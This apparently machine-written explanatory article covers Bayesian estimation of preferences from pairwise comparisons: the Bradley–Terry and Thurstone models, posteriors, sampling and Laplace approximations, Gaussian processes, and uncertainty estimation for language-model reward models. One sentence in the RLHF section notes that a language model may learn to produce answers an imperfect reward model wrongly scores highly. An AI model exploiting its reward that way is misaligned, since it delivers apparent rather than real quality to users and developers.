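# Bayesian preference learning from pairwise comparisons by several raters

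## How pairwise choices reveal a hidden score

Bayesian preference learning from pairwise comparisons is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much people value things, using only a record of which item in each pair they chose. The items can be recipes, photographs, essays or chatbot answers to the same question. A rater looks at two items and picks one. The statistician assumes that each item has a hidden number, its reward, and that items with higher rewards are chosen more often, then estimates the rewards from the choices. "Bayesian" means that the result is a probability distribution over the rewards that are plausible given the choices, rather than a single number for each item.

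*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, proposed a model of how people compare weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a slightly different model in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929) to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. The statistician Mark Glickman's commentary on Zermelo's paper, *Introductory note to 1928*, describes about 25 years of little activity before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. It is now called the Bradley–Terry model.

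### Comparing and grading

A rater can say which of two items is better without using a scale. Someone who grades one advertising slogan 80 out of 100 and another 60 has also said how much better the first is, but an 80 may mean something different to another rater. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), raters need careful training before they share a scale, and even then the scale varies between people, and within one person from day to day. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest in the subject to taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and the senses tire if a taster has to judge many samples at once.

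In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the two methods on seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They recruited 100 people per task and randomly assigned them either to type in numbers or to pick the larger of two. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could score both groups the same way. People who estimated distances between cities numerically got the order wrong 46% of the time, while those who compared directly got it wrong 17% of the time. For ages guessed from photographs, the error rates were 17% and 13%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks.

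Unlike distances and ages, preferences have no right answers. Two of the seven tasks were closer to matters of taste, so the researchers could only count how often raters contradicted one another. The rate was modestly lower with comparisons than with grades: 29% against 31% for slogans, and 22% against 27% for the relevance of images to a search. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures that accompany speech, reports a larger gain. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 with rating scales and 0.77 with pairwise choices, and raters spent about six seconds less on each pairwise page.

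A comparison yields a single bit of information, while a grade out of 100 can yield several. Shah and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any estimator could guarantee under each scheme. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so comparisons are more accurate only if they are sufficiently less noisy per judgement. The later *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives conditions for this that depend on the two noise levels and the range of the hidden values, but not on the number of items or judgements.

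Each comparison is recorded as a triple of rater, winner and loser. In a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. One line of the record might read "judge 1, diet 2, diet 1". Judge 1 chose diet 1 once and diets 2 and 3 seven times each, while judge 2 chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. Without the rater column, the totals are 8, 12 and 10, and the diets look about equal. But Bradley's test for disagreement between the judges, which uses that column, gives a chi-square of 8.50 on 2 degrees of freedom, a value that chance alone would reach in about one of seventy such experiments. The totals are not enough to tell whether one judge was less reliable or the two liked different pork.

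### From rewards to choices

Write r_i for the reward of item i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers item i to item j with probability

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this rule about multiplying odds is enough to derive the whole model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many other derivations.

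Thurstone noted that the same observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions, and inferred that the value the observer perceives in an item must fluctuate. In his model, each item's perceived value is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the item's reward, and the observer chooses the item with the higher draw. His simplest version, Case V, assumes that the draws are independent and that every bell curve has the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The difference between two draws then has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of choosing i over j is Φ((r_i − r_j)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 76% when i's reward is 1 unit higher than j's and 92% when it is 2 units higher.

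Those figures differ from Bradley and Terry's mostly because the units differ. If Thurstone's scale is stretched so that a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 89%, one percentage point from the Bradley–Terry figure. The remaining difference comes from the shape of the noise. If the random part of each draw follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the higher draw wins with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains this for the more general case of ranking several items. Hamilton and colleagues write that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, and that most authors use whichever makes the algebra easier.

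In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone wrote that the proportions are of similar judgements, not correct ones, because no objective test of correctness exists. He also recognised that moving from one observer to a group requires assuming that perceived excellence follows a bell curve across people too. He thought this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

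Bradley analyzes a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. He fits the model by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Expressed as rewards, with version 1 set at zero, his estimates are 0, 1.57, 0.75 and 0.28.

| Pair | Comparisons | Share recorded for the first | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 140 | 80% | 83% |
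| 3 against 1 | 54 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 against 1 | 57 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 against 3 | 63 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 against 4 | 58 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 against 4 | 0 | none | 62% |

Chance alone would often produce a misfit this large, and Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model here. In his experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer data well. When it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic the others lacked.

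The last row of the table gives the model's prediction for versions 3 and 4, which nobody compared. The model assumes a single reward per item, so it can compare these two versions through their results against versions 1 and 2. This assumption also reduces the number of values to estimate, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of items. Among 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, each with its own choice probability, and the model replaces these probabilities with 99 free numbers. However, it cannot represent some patterns of choice. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock–paper–scissors, where each item beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of rewards reproduces the choices. Whether people have stable preferences for such a model to find is a separate question.

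### Only differences count

Adding 100 to each of the four rewards in the taste test leaves every percentage in the right-hand column unchanged, because (r_i + 100) − (r_j + 100) = r_i − r_j. More comparisons therefore could not distinguish the two sets of rewards. Statisticians say that the rewards are identifiable only up to an additive constant. For this reason, analysts usually estimate the scores under a constraint, as Wu (2022) notes in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. By convention, they may make the rewards sum to zero or fix one item at zero, as with version 1 above.

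Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so a reward of zero does not mean that an item is worthless, and a negative reward does not mean that it is bad. Four excellent dishes and four dreadful ones could produce identical estimates. Doubling every reward, however, would raise a 73% choice probability to 88%, so the data can be used to estimate the scale of the rewards.

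The comparisons also have to link all the items. If raters compare soups only with soups and cakes only with cakes, each group has its own free constant, and we can't tell from the choices whether the best soup has a higher reward than the worst cake. Bradley calls a design connected when no group of items is cut off from the rest in this way.

### Language models

Developers of language models use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the procedure for statisticians. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. They then ask raters to compare two answers to the same prompt, because people often find it much easier to pick the better answer than to write an ideal one. In one record from PRISM, a collection of such feedback,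 the prompt asks who the South African president is. The rater preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that such facts change to one that said only "Jacob Zuma". Developers also need scores for answers nobody has compared, so they train a neural network, the reward model, to compute a reward r(x, y) from the text of a prompt x and an answer y. They adjust it to make σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) as high as possible across the recorded comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the language model may learn to produce answers that it wrongly scores highly instead of better answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward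 model. Since raters compare answers only within a prompt, the additive constant can differ between prompts, so a higher reward for an answer about cookery than for one about tax law need not mean that the cookery answer is better.

### From a best estimate to a posterior

Bradley's four numbers are a single best estimate, and so is the output of a reward model trained in the usual way. If raters chose item A over item B in 3 comparisons out of 4, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% chance of choosing A. The best-fitting gap would also be 1.10 if they had chosen A in 300 comparisons out of 400, though the larger sample would give more reason to trust it.

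A Bayesian analysis keeps the difference. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which rewards the analyst considers plausible before seeing any choices. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded choices under a given set of rewards; if the choices are independent once the rewards are given, it is a product with one factor per comparison. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution over rewards after the choices have been taken into account:

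p(r | choices) ∝ p(r) × ∏ σ(r_winner − r_loser).

Here r stands for the full set of rewards, and the product has one factor for each comparison. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst rescales the result to make the probabilities add up to 1.

If the prior treats every probability of choosing A over B as equally plausible, the posterior probability that B has the higher reward is 19% after A wins 3 of 4 comparisons. It is almost zero after A wins 300 of 400.

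Maximum likelihood fails when one side never loses. If A wins 3 out of 3 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap is infinite and the fitted model predicts that B will never win. Zermelo had to split his tournaments into parts to handle players who had won or lost every game. Glickman points out that a Bayesian analysis avoids this problem. With the same prior as before, 3 wins out of 3 give A an 80% chance of winning the next comparison. The prior also produces an answer for groups of items that nobody has compared with each other, but anything it adds about the gap between the groups comes from the analyst's assumption, not from the raters.

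The prior matters a good deal when there are few choices. An analyst who expected A and B to be nearly equal might give the gap between their rewards a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. After A won 3 of 4 choices, this analyst would still see about a 33% chance that B has the higher reward, compared with 19% for the other analyst. After A won 300 of 400, both would agree that A has the higher reward.

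## What a posterior over preferences contains and how it is computed

With only two items, the posterior has an exact formula. Write λ_i for e^(r_i), the exponential of item i's reward. This number is always positive, and the Bradley–Terry probability that item 1 beats item 2 becomes

p = λ_1/(λ_1 + λ_2).

The analyst needs a prior for λ_1 and λ_2. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) uses independent Gamma(a, b) distributions. A Gamma distribution covers the positive numbers and has mean a/b. The shape a controls how much the items are likely to differ, while b only sets the units of λ and cancels out of p. When a = 1, the prior for p is uniform between 0 and 1.

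Each win for item 1 multiplies the density of p by p, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − p. If raters choose item 1 in 7 of 10 comparisons, the posterior density is proportional to p^7(1 − p)^3, so the posterior is the Beta(8, 4) distribution. In general, w wins and l losses give Beta(1 + w, 1 + l).

The mean of Beta(8, 4) is 0.67, which is the chance that a rater will choose item 1 next time. Its standard deviation is 0.13. The chance that item 1 has the higher reward is the area under the density above p = 0.5, which is 0.89. A cook choosing one of two soups for the menu needs the 0.89, while a cook serving both needs the 0.67 to decide how much of each to make.

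If raters instead choose item 1 in 70 comparisons out of 100, the posterior is Beta(71, 31). The mean is 0.70, close to its earlier value, but the standard deviation is only 0.045, and the chance that item 1 has the higher reward is above 99.99%.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The drop in the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.045 reflects lower epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. As a rule of thumb, the standard deviation halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variability of the choices themselves. With p near 0.7, about three choices in ten will still go to item 2.

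The two add up. If a choice of item 1 counts as 1 and a choice of item 2 as 0, the variance of the next choice is

Var(choice) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where E stands for the average over the posterior. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. The epistemic term makes up 8% of the total after 10 comparisons and 1% after 100. So the extra 90 comparisons help a great deal in deciding which item is better, but they hardly improve a forecast of any single choice.

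Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the analyst has recorded. Item 1 could be chosen 7 times in 10 because one person wavers, or because seven people always choose it and three always choose item 2. The two cases look the same unless the analyst records which rater made each choice, which makes the choices in the second case almost entirely predictable.

### Why more items need an approximation

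One way to keep the exact formula is to give every pair its own Beta distribution. *Bayesian Active Learning for Comparative Judgement* (Gray, 2026), a thesis on marking students' work by comparison, does this. If one essay wins 3 of 5 comparisons against another, that pair gets a Beta(4, 3) distribution. However, comparing essay 1 with essay 2 and essay 2 with essay 3 doesn't change the distribution for essays 1 and 3.

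The Bradley–Terry model's single reward per item avoids this drawback, but it also ties the rewards together. If w_i is the number of times item i won and n_ij the number of comparisons between items i and j, the posterior is

p(λ | choices) ∝ p(λ) × ∏ λ_i^(w_i) / ∏ (λ_i + λ_j)^(n_ij),

where the second product has one factor for each pair. Every item appears in a sum with each item it has met, so the expression does not split into one piece per item, and there is no convenient formula for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trying every combination is hopeless. With 20 items, one of them fixed at zero, and 100 possible values for each of the others, there are 10^38 combinations. Bell-curve priors on the rewards don't help either, as *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) notes.

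### Drawing samples with imaginary arrival times

Caron and Doucet's solution is to add imaginary data that make the posterior simple. Suppose each comparison is a race. Item i arrives after a random time with an exponential distribution of rate λ_i, so items with larger λ tend to arrive sooner. The probability that item i arrives before item j is λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. (Minus the logarithm of an exponential arrival time has a Gumbel distribution, so this is the noisy-draw account of the model in another form.)

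Nobody observes the arrival times, but the computer can fill them in. For each pair, let Z_ij be the sum of the winners' arrival times over all n_ij races. The algorithm starts from any set of positive λs and repeats two steps:

1. For each pair that raters have compared, draw Z_ij from Gamma(n_ij, λ_i + λ_j).
2. For each item, draw a new λ_i from Gamma(a + w_i, b + Σ_j Z_ij).

Given the Z's, the troublesome sums disappear from the posterior and each λ_i has its own Gamma distribution, which a computer can sample directly. More wins for an item increase the first parameter of its distribution, which makes its λ larger on average, while longer races increase the second parameter, which makes it smaller.

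With two items and a = 1, the method reproduces the exact answer. After 7 wins in 10, step 2 draws λ_1 from Gamma(8, b + Z) and λ_2 from Gamma(4, b + Z). The share λ_1/(λ_1 + λ_2) then has the Beta(8, 4) distribution whatever the value of Z. With more items, the analyst needs thousands of rounds and discards the early ones, which still depend on the starting values. The remaining draws follow the posterior. The probability that item 5 is better than item 9 is the fraction of the remaining draws in which λ_5 exceeds λ_9. The analyst can estimate probabilities that have no simple formula in the same way, such as the probability that an item ranks among the top three.

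The only computational error in this method comes from using a finite number of draws. Successive draws resemble one another, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. Caron and Doucet found that their sampler moved through the possible values much faster than an earlier one when there were few observations.

The result still depends on the model and the prior. Under a Gamma(a, b) prior, the probability that one item beats another has a Beta(a, a) distribution before the analyst sees any choices. Its standard deviation is 0.29 when a = 1 and 0.15 when a = 5, so a larger a means a stronger prior belief that the items are alike. The likelihood treats the choices as independent. If one tired rater made all ten choices by clicking on the left-hand item, the posterior would be as narrow as if ten attentive people had made the same choices. The other methods below have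 the same problem.

Caron and Doucet also give a faster algorithm that finds only the peak of the posterior. It repeatedly replaces each λ_i with

(a − 1 + w_i) / (b + Σ_j n_ij/(λ_i + λ_j)).

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the old iterative procedure for maximum likelihood. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends it to raters of unknown reliability. The peak is a single set of rewards, so it leaves out the posterior's spread. Caron and Doucet compared predictions made from the peak with predictions averaged over the posterior, using the first 95 months of a record of 65,053 chess games between 8,631 players to predict the last five. The averaged predictions had smaller errors.

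### Items that have won every comparison

Maximum likelihood gives an unbeaten item an infinite reward because the data violate a more general condition. A finite estimate exists only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other group. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) considers data that violate this condition and uses Caron and Doucet's Gamma priors as one remedy.

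The posterior stays finite, but it depends heavily on the prior. Suppose A has beaten B in all n of their comparisons and the prior on p is uniform. The posterior mean of the gap between their rewards is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.8 after 3 wins, 2.9 after 10 and 5.2 after 100. The standard deviation barely changes, falling from 1.4 to 1.3 over the same range. The wins are evidence against a small gap, but A would win practically every time whether the gap was 8 or 12, so only the prior makes 12 less plausible than 8.

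The answer therefore depends on the prior. After 100 wins out of 100, a uniform prior on p gives a posterior for the gap that peaks at 4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance that B wins the next comparison. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on each reward, the peak is at 3.9 and the chance is 2%. Analysts using either prior would be sure that A is better, but their estimates of how often B will win would differ by a factor of two, and the choices so far can't show which estimate is right.

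Analysts who report only the posterior's peak can run into the original problem of infinite rewards again. Gray compares the peak and the mean for an item that keeps winning. With a uniform prior, the density of p peaks at 100% after a single win, which implies an infinite reward. The mean is 67% after one win and 92% after ten. Caron and Doucet's peak-finding formula has the same problem when a = 1, because an item with no wins gets λ = 0. Choosing a above 1 prevents this.

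Caron and Doucet's analysis of the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, shows how much this can matter for items with few comparisons. Each race ranked 43 drivers, so Caron and Doucet used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. Four of the 87 drivers had come last in every race they entered. An earlier maximum-likelihood analysis had to leave these four out, but Caron and Doucet point out that a Bayesian analysis can include them. The table gives their estimates for two other drivers, on a scale where 0 is an equal share of the total skill.

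| Driver | Races | Average place | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P. Jones | 1 | 4th | 2.74 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| M. Martin | 36 | 12th | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Maximum likelihood places Jones far ahead because of one good race. The posterior mean places Martin ahead, and the posterior standard deviation for Jones is almost three times that for Martin. One race gives little information about a driver, so the estimate for Jones stays close to the prior.

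### The Laplace approximation

Sampling can be slow when there are many items. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve with one dimension per reward. The bell curve is centred at the posterior's peak, and the curvature there determines its spread. The more steeply the posterior falls away from its peak, the narrower the range of plausible rewards.

To find the peak, the analyst can start with every reward at zero and apply Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the logarithm of the posterior, jumps to the top of the parabola and repeats until the rewards stop changing. With a bell-curve prior, the Bradley–Terry posterior has only one peak, so the search can't settle on the wrong one. The analyst then computes a matrix H of second derivatives at the peak, with the sign reversed. For the Bradley–Terry model with a prior standard deviation of τ for each reward,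 its entries are

H_ii = 1/τ² + Σ_j n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij) and H_ij = −n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij),

where p_ij is the probability, at the peak, that item i beats item j. The inverse of H gives the variances and covariances of the rewards. A comparison between evenly matched items adds 0.25 to the curvature, and a comparison with a 95% favourite adds less than 0.05. So close contests reduce the uncertainty most.

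*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) describes the same approximation for rewards estimated from comparisons made by language models. Researchers also apply it to only the last layer of a reward model when applying it to the whole network would take too much computation. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) rates 60 American college teams, starting from a flat prior. With this prior, adding a constant to every reward leaves the posterior unchanged, so H has no ordinary inverse. The paper instead uses a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the direction in which all rewards shift equally.

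The approximation assumes the posterior is close to a bell curve. With two items, we can check this assumption against the exact answer. The table uses the uniform prior on p and shows the gap between the rewards of A and B.

| A's record against B | Laplace: centre and standard deviation | Exact: mean and standard deviation | Chance that B is better: Laplace | Chance that B is better: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
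| 7 wins in 10 | 0.69 ± 0.61 | 0.76 ± 0.65 | 13% | 11% |
| 70 wins in 100 | 0.83 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.22 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 3 wins in 3 | 1.39 ± 1.12 | 1.83 ± 1.39 | 11% | 6% |
| 10 wins in 10 | 2.40 ± 1.04 | 2.93 ± 1.32 | 1.1% | 0.05% |

The approximation is good when both items have won some comparisons, and excellent when there are many. It is poor when A has won them all, because the choices then put no upper limit on the gap and the exact posterior has a long tail towards large gaps. A symmetric bell curve can't match that one-sided tail, so it leaves out some of the large gaps and gives too much probability to B being better.

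Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, describe the same error in predicting yes-or-no labels. Their simplest example has one hidden value, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and a single "yes" observation. The exact posterior has a mean of 3.9, with 6% of its probability below zero. The Laplace approximation is centred on the posterior's peak, at 1.9, and puts 21% below zero. They explain that the peak becomes less typical of the posterior as the number of hidden values grows, so the approximation underestimates how far the values are from zero and makes overly cautious predictions. They found expectation propagation more accurate. It also fits a normal distribution, but by matching means and variances instead of the peak.

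An analyst can also correct for errors in the Laplace approximation by reweighting draws from it. The college hockey paper draws 1,000 sets of team strengths from the approximation and weights each by the true posterior density divided by the approximation's density, so sets that the approximation makes too rare count for more. This works if the two distributions overlap well; otherwise, a handful of draws receive nearly all the weight.

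### Gaussian processes and items nobody has compared

So far, every item has had a separate reward, so a new item starts with nothing but the prior. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, make the reward a function of the item's features, such as the amounts of salt and cream in a soup. Their prior is a Gaussian process. For any set of items, the rewards follow a joint bell curve, and a similarity function called a kernel gives the covariance between each two rewards. One choice is

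k(x, x′) = exp(−κ|x − x′|²/2),

where x and x′ are the features of two items. Identical items have a covariance of 1, and the covariance falls towards 0 as the items get further apart. A large κ makes it fall quickly. With κ = 1, it is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

For the choices, they use Thurstone's normal noise, so the probability of choosing item v over item u is Φ((r(v) − r(u))/(√2 s)), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. They find the peak of the posterior, which is again unique, and apply the Laplace approximation. If Σ is the matrix of covariances from the kernel and Λ is the curvature contributed by the choices, the covariance matrix of the posterior is (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹. The estimated reward of a new item x is

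m(x) = k(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r̂,

where k(x) lists the new item's covariances with the items that raters have compared, and r̂ lists the rewards of those items at the peak. So the estimate is a weighted sum of the known rewards, and similar items tend to get more weight.

Take soups A and B, with very different recipes and a covariance of 0. Each reward has a prior standard deviation of 1, and s is set so that the probability of choosing A is Φ(r_A − r_B). Raters choose A in 7 comparisons out of 10. Nobody has tasted soup C, which has a covariance of 0.8 with A and 0 with B, or soup D, which resembles neither. The method gives these results:

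| Soup | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | Chance of being better than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.73 | 89% |
| C | 0.19 | 0.84 | 73% |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 58% |

Soup C inherits most of A's estimate, with more uncertainty. Soup D keeps its prior, but the chance that it is better than B is above half because B has done badly.

The estimated reward of B is −0.24, also with a standard deviation of 0.73. Someone who saw only these figures might think that the gap of 0.48 between A and B was very uncertain. If the two errors were independent, its standard deviation would be 1.04, and the chance that A is better would be only 68%. In fact the standard deviation of the gap is 0.40, because the choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which may both be too high or too low together. An error bar for each item is therefore not enough to compare items, and a posterior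 has to include the covariances too. Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian preference learning for crowds*, give the resulting probability that a rater chooses a over b as

Φ( (m_a − m_b) / √(1 + C_aa + C_bb − 2C_ab) ),

where C_aa and C_bb are the posterior variances and C_ab is the covariance. The 1 under the root is the noise in the choice, and the other three terms are the epistemic uncertainty about the gap. For A and B, the formula gives 67%.

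These results depend on the kernel's assumption that items with similar features have similar rewards. If C contains an ingredient that most people dislike and the features don't include it, the 73% is wrong, and the posterior doesn't show the error. The choice of κ also matters, because a small κ makes each comparison affect the estimated rewards of many items. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values of κ and s that make the recorded choices most probable, then treat them as known. They acknowledge that a full Bayesian treatment would average over the plausible values, but say that this could take too much computing. Ignoring the uncertainty about κ and s tends to make the posterior too narrow, especially with few comparisons.

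The Laplace approximation also introduces error. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) proved in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* that the exact posterior in this model is a skew Gaussian process, a lopsided version of the bell curve. It is lopsided because each choice removes much of the prior probability on the side where the losing item has the higher reward. They also showed how to sample from the exact posterior by adding a draw from an ordinary bell curve to a draw from one with a side cut off. They concluded that the Laplace approximation is usually very poor. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) gives an example with 45 comparisons among 25 points in which neither the Laplace approximation nor expectation propagation matched the exact posterior.

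In that example, each point took part in fewer than four comparisons on average. The two-item table suggests that the approximation should do worst with so few comparisons, since short records are often one-sided. With dozens of mixed results per item, the skewness matters much less. *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* (2024) reports that bell-curve approximations in general have theoretical support for large samples, but that the posterior is often noticeably skewed in practice. *DT-PBO* (2025) still uses the Laplace approximation, describing the exact posterior as computationally intractable. Even the sampling method of Benavoli and his co-authors is exact only for a given kernel, and they choose the kernel's parameters by an approximate calculation that splits the data into batches of 30.

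The time and memory needed for all these calculations grow quickly with the amount of data. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives the time as proportional to the cube of the size of the training data, and the memory as proportional to its square. Ten times as many items therefore take about a thousand times as long. A common remedy is to summarise the function by its values at a small number of well-chosen points. Simpson and Gurevych combine this with a method that improves an approximate posterior using a different sample of the choices at each step, so the computation per step doesn't depend on the amount of data. They developed it for data from thousands of users. It adds another approximation on top of the bell curve.

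Chu and Ghahramani's model also assumes that a single reward function ranks all the items. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops this assumption and places the prior on a function of two items that measures how strongly the first is preferred to the second. This function can represent cyclic preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, but it does not give each item a reward that could be used to rank the items.

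## Uncertainty in reward models for language models

A reward model computes a reward from the text of an answer, much as Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process computes one from a soup's ingredients. A reward model's features, however, are also learned. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model with a small "head". The remaining layers turn a prompt x and an answer y into a long list of numbers, the embedding z, and the head turns z into a reward. The simplest head is a weighted sum, r(x, y) = θᵀz, with one weight in θ for each number in z. According to Liu and colleagues, the embedding has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers).

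A full posterior would be a distribution over all seven billion parameters. The Laplace approximation needs a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter, which would take up about 200 million terabytes. It would also fit poorly, because it uses a single bell curve and the posterior has a great many peaks, since swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves every reward unchanged. Sampling avoids the matrix, but each step of an exact sampler has to run the network on every answer in the data. With 62,000 comparisons, 10,000 steps would process more than a billion answers.

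Standard training finds one setting of the parameters and gives one reward per answer. To also estimate the uncertainty u(x, y), researchers either train several versions of part of the network or apply Bayesian methods to a small part of it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four common methods. All four are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, since the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for variation in the raters' choices. Reward models that predict a separate variance for each answer are meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty instead.

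### Ensembles of heads and adapters

An ensemble is a set of reward models that start from different random weights and learn the same task. In the cheapest version, the members share one frozen language model and differ only in their heads. The ETH researchers train K = 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. If r_k is the reward from head k, the ensemble's reward r is the average of the r_k, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

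u(x, y) = √( Σ_k (r_k(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1) ).

A penalty during training keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. Where the comparisons carry little information, the heads stay near these different starting points and give different rewards, but more information brings their rewards closer together. The random starting weights therefore act roughly like a prior.

The ensemble only loosely resembles a posterior, though. When A had won 7 of 10 comparisons with B, the exact posterior for the gap between their rewards had a standard deviation of 0.65. Without the penalty, every member trained on those ten choices would converge to the same best-fitting gap, 0.85, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. The members have different starting points but the same data, so the differences between their estimates don't reflect the chance variation in the raters' choices. Some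 researchers deal with this by training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons.

Heads on a frozen language model also share the same embedding, so none of them can use information it leaves out. Low-rank adapters let the ensemble members differ throughout the network. An adapter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and the rank of 16 used at ETH, the correction has 131,072 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. The researchers train eight adapters, each with its own linear head, and calculate r and u as before. The disagreement now includes differences in the embedding.

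Adapters take more computation to use, because each answer has to go through the network eight times, while 20 heads can share one pass. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computation that ensembles need as a reason to look for a lighter method.

### Dropout and the Bayesian last layer

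Dropout needs only one trained network. At each training step, dropout sets a few randomly chosen numbers in z to zero, which discourages the network from depending heavily on any of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, calculates the reward 20 times with different numbers set to zero, and uses the standard deviation of the results as u.

In *RewardUQ*, the rewards for this method come from a language model trained by direct preference optimisation. Such a model implies a reward:

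r(x, y) = c log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt.

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model produces answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before this training, and c is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With c = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable gets a reward of 0.23 plus the constant.

With dropout, u measures how much the reward depends on particular numbers in the embedding. The value of u also depends on the share of numbers set to zero, which the analyst chooses (the ETH researchers tried 1%, 5% and 10%). For a fixed share, u need not shrink as comparisons accumulate, so it can behave quite differently from a posterior standard deviation.

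The Bayesian linear head is the closest of the four to the methods for small sets of items. It freezes the language model, uses r = θᵀz, and applies the Laplace approximation to θ alone. If each weight has a bell-curve prior with standard deviation τ, the curvature matrix is

H = I/τ² + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the sum has one term per comparison, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, and p is the fitted probability of the choice. The uncertainty of an answer's reward is

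u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, H has about 17 million entries, which a computer can easily store.

Suppose z has only two entries, which measure how formal and how technical an answer is, and τ = 1. Raters have compared 99 pairs of answers that differ by one unit in formality and are equally technical. Following earlier work, the ETH researchers leave out the factor p(1 − p) because H then takes less computation to update. Without it, H is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. An answer with z = (1, 0) has u = 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) has u = 1, because the comparisons contain a lot of information about the value of formality and none about the value of technical detail.

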